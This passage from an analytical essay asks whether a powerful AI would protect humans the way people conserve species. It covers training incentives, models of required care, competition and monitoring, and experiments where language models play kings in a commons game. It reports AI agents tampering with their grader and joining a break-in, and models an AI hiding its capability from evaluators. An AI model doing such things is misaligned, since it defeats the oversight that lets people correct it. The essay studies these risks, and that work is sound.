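People could reasonably disagree about the order. Someone who would rather be a contented dog than a hungry wolf might put the zoo above the reserve, and someone else might prefer a cage to having their mind edited. Kaebnick and colleagues are stricter about the bottom of the scale, and count a species as extinct if it survives only in holding facilities.

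Biologists and governments use "conserve" for nearly everything in the table except the last row. A self-governing people can change its customs, cut down its forest or send its protector away, and a promise to conserve it includes none of those rights. Wozniak's well-kept dogs would belong near the zoo giraffes, while the expanding civilisation that Musk hopes for would need much of what the last row lists.

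## Whether the human pattern would carry over to AI

The argument's fifth premise is that whatever made humans protective would also act on an AI. Most of the evidence from human history and experiments suggests that power and security free people to act on what they already want. For example, people kept some horses after tractors replaced them because they already liked horses. An AI would therefore need some concern for humans before it became powerful, or a tendency to develop it later. Either would have to come from its training instead of from evolution and a human upbringing.

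### What training puts into an AI

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust a network until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. In the second, they give it questions and tasks, and adjust it to do more of whatever earns good marks from people or automatic graders. The model ends up with whatever tendencies produced good predictions and good marks, rather than a list of values that developers typed in.

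Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researchers who reject the analogy with conservation, doubt that this process would produce the right kind of concern. In "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI could behave well 95 per cent of the time for many different reasons, most of which would not lead it to treat people well once it could reshape the world. Similarly, a call-centre worker may be polite because he is kind, because his manager records the calls, or because polite calls end sooner, but only kindness would make him polite to a stranger on the bus.

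Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that an AI would come to care about something just because it often appears in the training text. They suspect that picking up odd new concerns from those around us is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if a young AI did pick up such a concern, they mostly expect it to disappear when the AI begins to reflect on and change itself.

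Some recent behaviour supports their worry about marks. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did this even though they had presumably learned from a great deal of human writing about honesty.

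Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues the opposite. He says language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because their training text contains both. To predict what a nurse will say to a frightened patient, for instance, a model needs some grasp of what the nurse is trying to do. He also thinks language models lack any drive to preserve themselves, dominate others or compete for resources. Living things have such drives because they die if they stop maintaining themselves, whereas a language model takes its goals from its users.

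If Heylighen is right, AI is less dangerous than many people think, but the analogy with conservation doesn't apply. A system that never felt fear can't become gentler by losing it, and a system that takes its goals from users will protect humanity only if a user wants it to. The behavior of the agents in OpenAI's test makes it harder to believe that trained systems only do what their users intend, although Heylighen could reply that people gave those agents the goal of scoring well.

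Human writing also contains much besides kindness, including arguments for factory farming as well as against it, and many examples of deference to rank. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six language models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. When one character made a harmful request, the other agreed more often if the request came from the character of higher rank. GPT-5 agreed to 7.4 per cent of harmful requests from the higher-ranked character and 5.2 per cent from the lower-ranked one. The effect is small, and it concerns deference to the strong rather than care for the weak. But it suggests that models can pick up unattractive human habits from the same text that might teach them kindness.

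Sympathy evolved in ancestors who could not work out exactly which kind acts would benefit them. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so if kindness ever lowers its scores, further training may remove the kindness. But being kind to people is usually a good way to earn high scores from them, and nothing in human evolution rewarded kindness to wolves so directly.

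### When an AI no longer has to please people

Security could have a different effect on an AI than it had on people. When farmers no longer had to fear wolves, they lost a reason to kill them. An AI that people could no longer retrain or switch off would lose a similar reason to harm them, but it would also lose a reason to behave well.

Mohseni shows how hard it could be to tell in advance which effect would be stronger. Suppose people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such AIs are not too common. Let V be what an AI gains by being allowed to continue, and η the chance that an evaluation catches it hiding its ability. If a highly capable AI would lose less than (1 − η)V by hiding, it will hide, whether or not it cares about people. With V at 100 and η at 0.3, for example, it will hide if it would lose less than 70 by doing so. It may hide because it hopes to help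 people or because it wants their resources.

Lo and Zhao conclude that helpful AI systems can become common if people restrict systems that work only for themselves. But once the restrictions end, the helpful behaviour gradually disappears unless something else continues to reward it. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would act after it became secure.

### Less reason to harm

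In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes making capable AIs more secure by giving them some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. An AI that could then pursue its goals openly would have less reason to deceive or fight people. The proposal relies on incentives and doesn't require the AI to care about anyone.

In the discussion below the essay, Barnett extends this reasoning to a time when AIs run most of the economy. They could then harm humans more easily but would have less reason to, because humans would seldom be in their way. He compares humans in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who hardly ever interfere with anyone else's plans. But if hunter-gatherers controlled the major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

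Barnett admits that humans might instead be like wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests without having anything against them. He gives three reasons to expect humans to fare better. Humans can negotiate, trade and keep agreements. They might also enhance themselves enough to stay relevant. And AIs might adopt a norm of protecting the less capable, because each of them could one day be outclassed by a newer AI, much as people protect the old partly because they expect to grow old.

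His comparison with hunter-gatherers is less comforting than he intends. Loggers and miners bear the world's uncontacted peoples no grudge, but they threaten many of them because they want the resources on their land. The Cherokee negotiated, traded and kept agreements, and still lost their country. The norm among AIs is a more original idea, but an AI that spares humans today benefits only if tomorrow's stronger AIs follow the same norm, and by then it can no longer make them do so.

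The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett in the same discussion, objects that norms work among humans because nearly everyone wants the approval of people they respect. Among agents without that desire, a rule would hold only while somebody had the power to enforce it. The AIs could also agree among themselves to take everything humans own. As humans grew weaker, any deal they could make to avoid this would get worse, until the best offer might be a painless death. Barnett thinks this is too gloomy, because he expects AIs to create so much new wealth that humans could secure a comfortable retirement even if they got a poor deal.

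Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, humans lose nothing when it stops dealing with them. But humans could become much worse off without any violence if AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials. Barnett's reassurance therefore depends on whether an AI would want the resources people need to live.

### A billionth of the sunlight

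An AI might have to give up very little to keep humans alive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the light the AI collects by less than a billionth.

An online essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, uses this kind of arithmetic to make the hopeful case. It argues that the species people lose today are mostly expensive or difficult to save, and that farm animals suffer because people want something from their bodies. A fully developed AI would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to treat them as livestock, and it could protect them with such a trivial share of its resources that even slight concern would be enough. The essay suggests that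 training on human writing might produce about as much concern as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would want to save if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. Humans could then live very well, but they would have no say over nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies that the essay considers within reach.

Human behaviour gives this some support. The species conservation projects that researchers added up for 1992 to 2016 cost between one and two millionths of world output over that period. That share leaves out most conservation spending, yet it is still thousands of times larger than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

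Yudkowsky replies that an owner can refuse to give up even a small share. The equivalent share of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about 170 billion dollars is 77 dollars, and he won't send you that just because he can afford to. The comparison is a little unfair, because a billionaire hears from many strangers, while an AI would have only one humanity to consider. Rich people also pay for things that interest them. A reader of the hopeful essay gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who had Apollo rocket engines raised from the seabed for a museum, but adds that other people didn't get to choose what he spent the money on.

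Sparing humanity would also have drawbacks for an AI beyond the lost sunlight. An AI in a hurry to expand might want to use Earth's surface for industry first, and the surviving humans might build a rival AI. The hopeful essay's author concedes in the comments that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and old records, which would preserve humanity but do nothing for anyone now alive. Another reader points out that the hoped-for outcome depends on a narrow range of concern, because an AI that cared slightly less would let humans die out and one that cared slightly more would share some power with them.

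*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives personal guesses that, if misaligned AIs took control, about half of all living people would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. These guesses rest on the view that such AIs might have some motive to keep people alive, or that something outside them might give them one. Without any such motive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

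Soares and Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that slight concern for humans could take many forms, and a small share of resources would be enough only if the AI used it for the right thing. They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first that happened to destroy humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter the humans it kept.

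The same objection applies to Musk's hope that an AI would keep humans because they are interesting. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns that the result would probably be horrible if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible. The AI's preferred version of humans might be quite different from people living as they choose.

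These examples show that slight concern could go wrong, but not how likely each mistake is. An AI that learned from human writing would not pick a meaning of "what people want" at random, because it would have to know the ordinary meaning to answer its users' questions. Soares and Yudkowsky would reply, correctly, that an AI can know what people mean without caring about it. The disagreement is therefore about whether training would lead an AI to care about what people want in the ordinary sense, and neither side can yet show whether it would.

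### How much care would be enough

Mohseni's model gives a way to calculate how much weight, α, an AI would have to put on human well-being. Suppose the AI no longer needs humans. It controls one unit of resources, and its capability, κ, is how much of its goal it can achieve with that unit.

Humans with a share x of the resources have a well-being of 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their well-being was

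b = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632.

AI technology raises s, so humans can reach the same level with only a 1/s share. If s is 100, they need one per cent.

Leaving humans the share x costs the AI κx of its own goal, to which it gives the weight 1 − α. In return, human well-being rises from nothing to b, to which it gives the weight α. The AI will prefer this to keeping everything only if αb is at least (1 − α)κx, or

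α ≥ κx/(κx + b).

If x is 0.01 and κ is 100, κx is 1 and the AI needs an α of at least 1/1.632, or about 0.61. If κ rises to 10,000 while x stays the same, κx is 100 and the minimum α is about 0.99. But x may also fall as technology improves, as the table shows.

| Capability κ | Least care needed if s stays at 100 | If s grows tenfold when κ grows a hundredfold | If s grows as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|---|
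| 100 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The individual values of α mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's goal and human well-being. The trend is more informative. In the second column, to protect humans, the AI must value a unit of their well-being at 1.6 units of its own goal when κ is 100, and at 158 units when κ is 10,000. An AI whose care stayed the same would protect humans while it was fairly weak and abandon them as it grew stronger, the opposite of what the analogy with conservation predicts. For the analogy to hold, the AI's care would have to grow about as fast as its capability.

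The formula also gives only a minimum value of α. In the first row, an AI that could dictate terms would need an α of 0.73 instead of 0.61, because it could decide separately about each small slice of resources. The last slice that humans need benefits them less than the first, so an AI that would rather give them the whole share than nothing might still keep the last slice.

### Insatiable goals

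The middle two columns of the table depend on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. An AI's goals are insatiable if, as it becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources keeps rising relative to the value of that unit to humans at their old standard of living. This requires that the AI never reach a point where it has enough, and that its ability to use resources grow faster than humans' ability to use them.

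An AI that wanted only to run a city's trains on time could do that with a few power stations, while one that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use every star it reached. If an AI's goals can be fully met with limited resources, the care it needs stays below some limit less than 1, however capable it becomes.

This also explains why the two sides disagree about the sunlight. People can easily give up a small share of a fortune because each extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. Arnault would not notice the loss of 77 dollars. But if an AI's output rises in proportion to its resources, the last billionth is worth as much to it as any other, and owning more stars doesn't reduce what it loses by leaving us our sunlight. The argument requires that loss to matter little to the AI, and a small percentage doesn't guarantee that.

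We can apply the formula to Yudkowsky's figure by assuming that Earth's sunlight is all people would need to stay as well off as before AI, which makes x 4.5 ten-billionths. At a capability of one million, the AI needs an α of only about 0.0007, so the hopeful essay is right that hardly any care would be enough. At a capability of one trillion, it needs about 0.999. Nobody knows which capability figure is closer to the truth, or even how to measure κ for a real system.

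One argument that an AI's goals would be insatiable is that more resources make almost any open-ended goal easier to achieve. But an AI's goals may not be open-ended. A system that learned from human writing might have many separate goals, most of them fairly easy to satisfy, and developers can give it limited tasks. Mohseni accepts that the premise could be false, and says that people should learn to make AI goals satiable while they still have some leverage.

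He also considers the objection that economic growth will make it easy to provide for humans. In the model, growth makes humans easier to satisfy but gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to do so. For an AI that does care, growth helps only as long as s keeps up with κ. People need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. Capability presumably has physical limits too, so s may not have to keep up with κ forever.

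Humans may also want more than their old standard of living. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with a bounded goal would need few resources to satisfy people who care only about what they consume. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it must care enough to accept correction, even if its goal is bounded. An AI might therefore care enough to give people a pleasant life but not enough to let them overrule it.

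### Competition between AIs

There will probably be many AI systems, and those that keep more for themselves may spread faster. Suppose that caring systems leave humans a share x of their resources and uncaring ones leave nothing. Monitors catch an uncaring system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Mohseni finds that uncaring systems spread if

σq < x.

If humans need one per cent of a system's resources, monitors can protect them by catching one uncaring system in fifty and taking half of what it has. The less humans need, the weaker the penalties that would protect them. This supports the hopeful case, as long as someone can still impose the penalties.

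If the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, the protection can fail. If the expected penalty is 5 per cent when every monitor is honest, and the human share is 1 per cent, caring systems outcompete uncaring ones as long as fewer than 80 per cent of the systems are uncaring. Above that level, there are too few honest monitors and the uncaring systems take over. A single AI that cares a great deal may not be enough either, because it spends resources on supporting humans while its competitors keep theirs.

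A country that protects whales doesn't usually lose its territory to one that hunts them. If AIs compete much more fiercely than countries do, they could start out caring about weaker parties as much as people care about whales and still lose that concern. Lo and Zhao add that natural selection might preserve some helpful behaviour among AIs, but less than humans would need to survive.

### Language models as bosses and kings

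*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the "bosses and kings" experiment to test how language models with power treat weaker parties. Four copies of the same model play the commons game. The pool is still 120 dollars and ordinary players can still take at most 30, but the game lasts up to twelve rounds instead of one. In each round, a player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four players leave. The remaining pool then doubles, up to a maximum of 120 dollars, so the players can together take 60 dollars from a full pool every round without shrinking it. If they leave less than 12 dollars, the pool collapses and the game ends.

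As in the human experiment, the players are either four equals, three ordinary players and a boss who moves last under the same limit as the others, or three ordinary players and a king who moves last and can take everything left. Borah added a harsher version, in which the king first tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. For six of the models, the table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

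| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool survived was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. The pool tended to collapse sooner when the leader took more.

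GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run with a boss but in no run with a king, where the pool lasted only 3.8 rounds on average. Yet the leader took about 37 per cent of what the others had left in both cases. The boss may have been no more considerate than the king, with the 30-dollar limit protecting the pool. Similarly, the same human preferences could explain the behaviour of both bosses and kings.

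Five runs is a small sample, although chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as five against none. Borah also set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the five runs may have been nearly identical. The models tested, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, are also much less capable than systems released since.

The results give no clear sign that more capable models treat weaker players better. The smaller models did worst, but GPT-5 did worse as king than the older GPT-4o. Gemini-3.1-Flash sustained the pool in every run as king. It took about 15 per cent of what remained, less than any other king.

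Lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the collapses. When Borah asked six of the models separately whether taking everything at once or taking a sustainable amount over many rounds would yield more, they chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, but still ruined the pool within a round or two when it was king.

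However, a king who ruins the pool also hurts itself. Suppose the other three players take 15 dollars each from a full pool, which leaves 75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 dollars and ends the game. A king who takes 15 earns 20 dollars, and the pool refills. A completely selfish king could earn 245 dollars by doing this for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth. So whether a king preserves the pool may depend on how well it plans rather than on how much it cares about the other players.

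The last round distinguishes foresight from care better than earlier rounds do, because the king has no future income to protect. If the king takes the remaining $75, it ends up $6.25 better off than if it took nothing, and the other three players lose $56.25 in total. A king who valued a dollar for the others at more than a ninth of a dollar for itself would take nothing. In the successful runs that Borah illustrates, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took very little in the early rounds and then a large share in the last one. This looks more like prudence than concern for the other players.

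The weaker players were copies of the model that played king, so the game can't show how a model would treat beings unlike itself. A model that treats the exercise as a game may also just try to win, as a kind person does at Monopoly.
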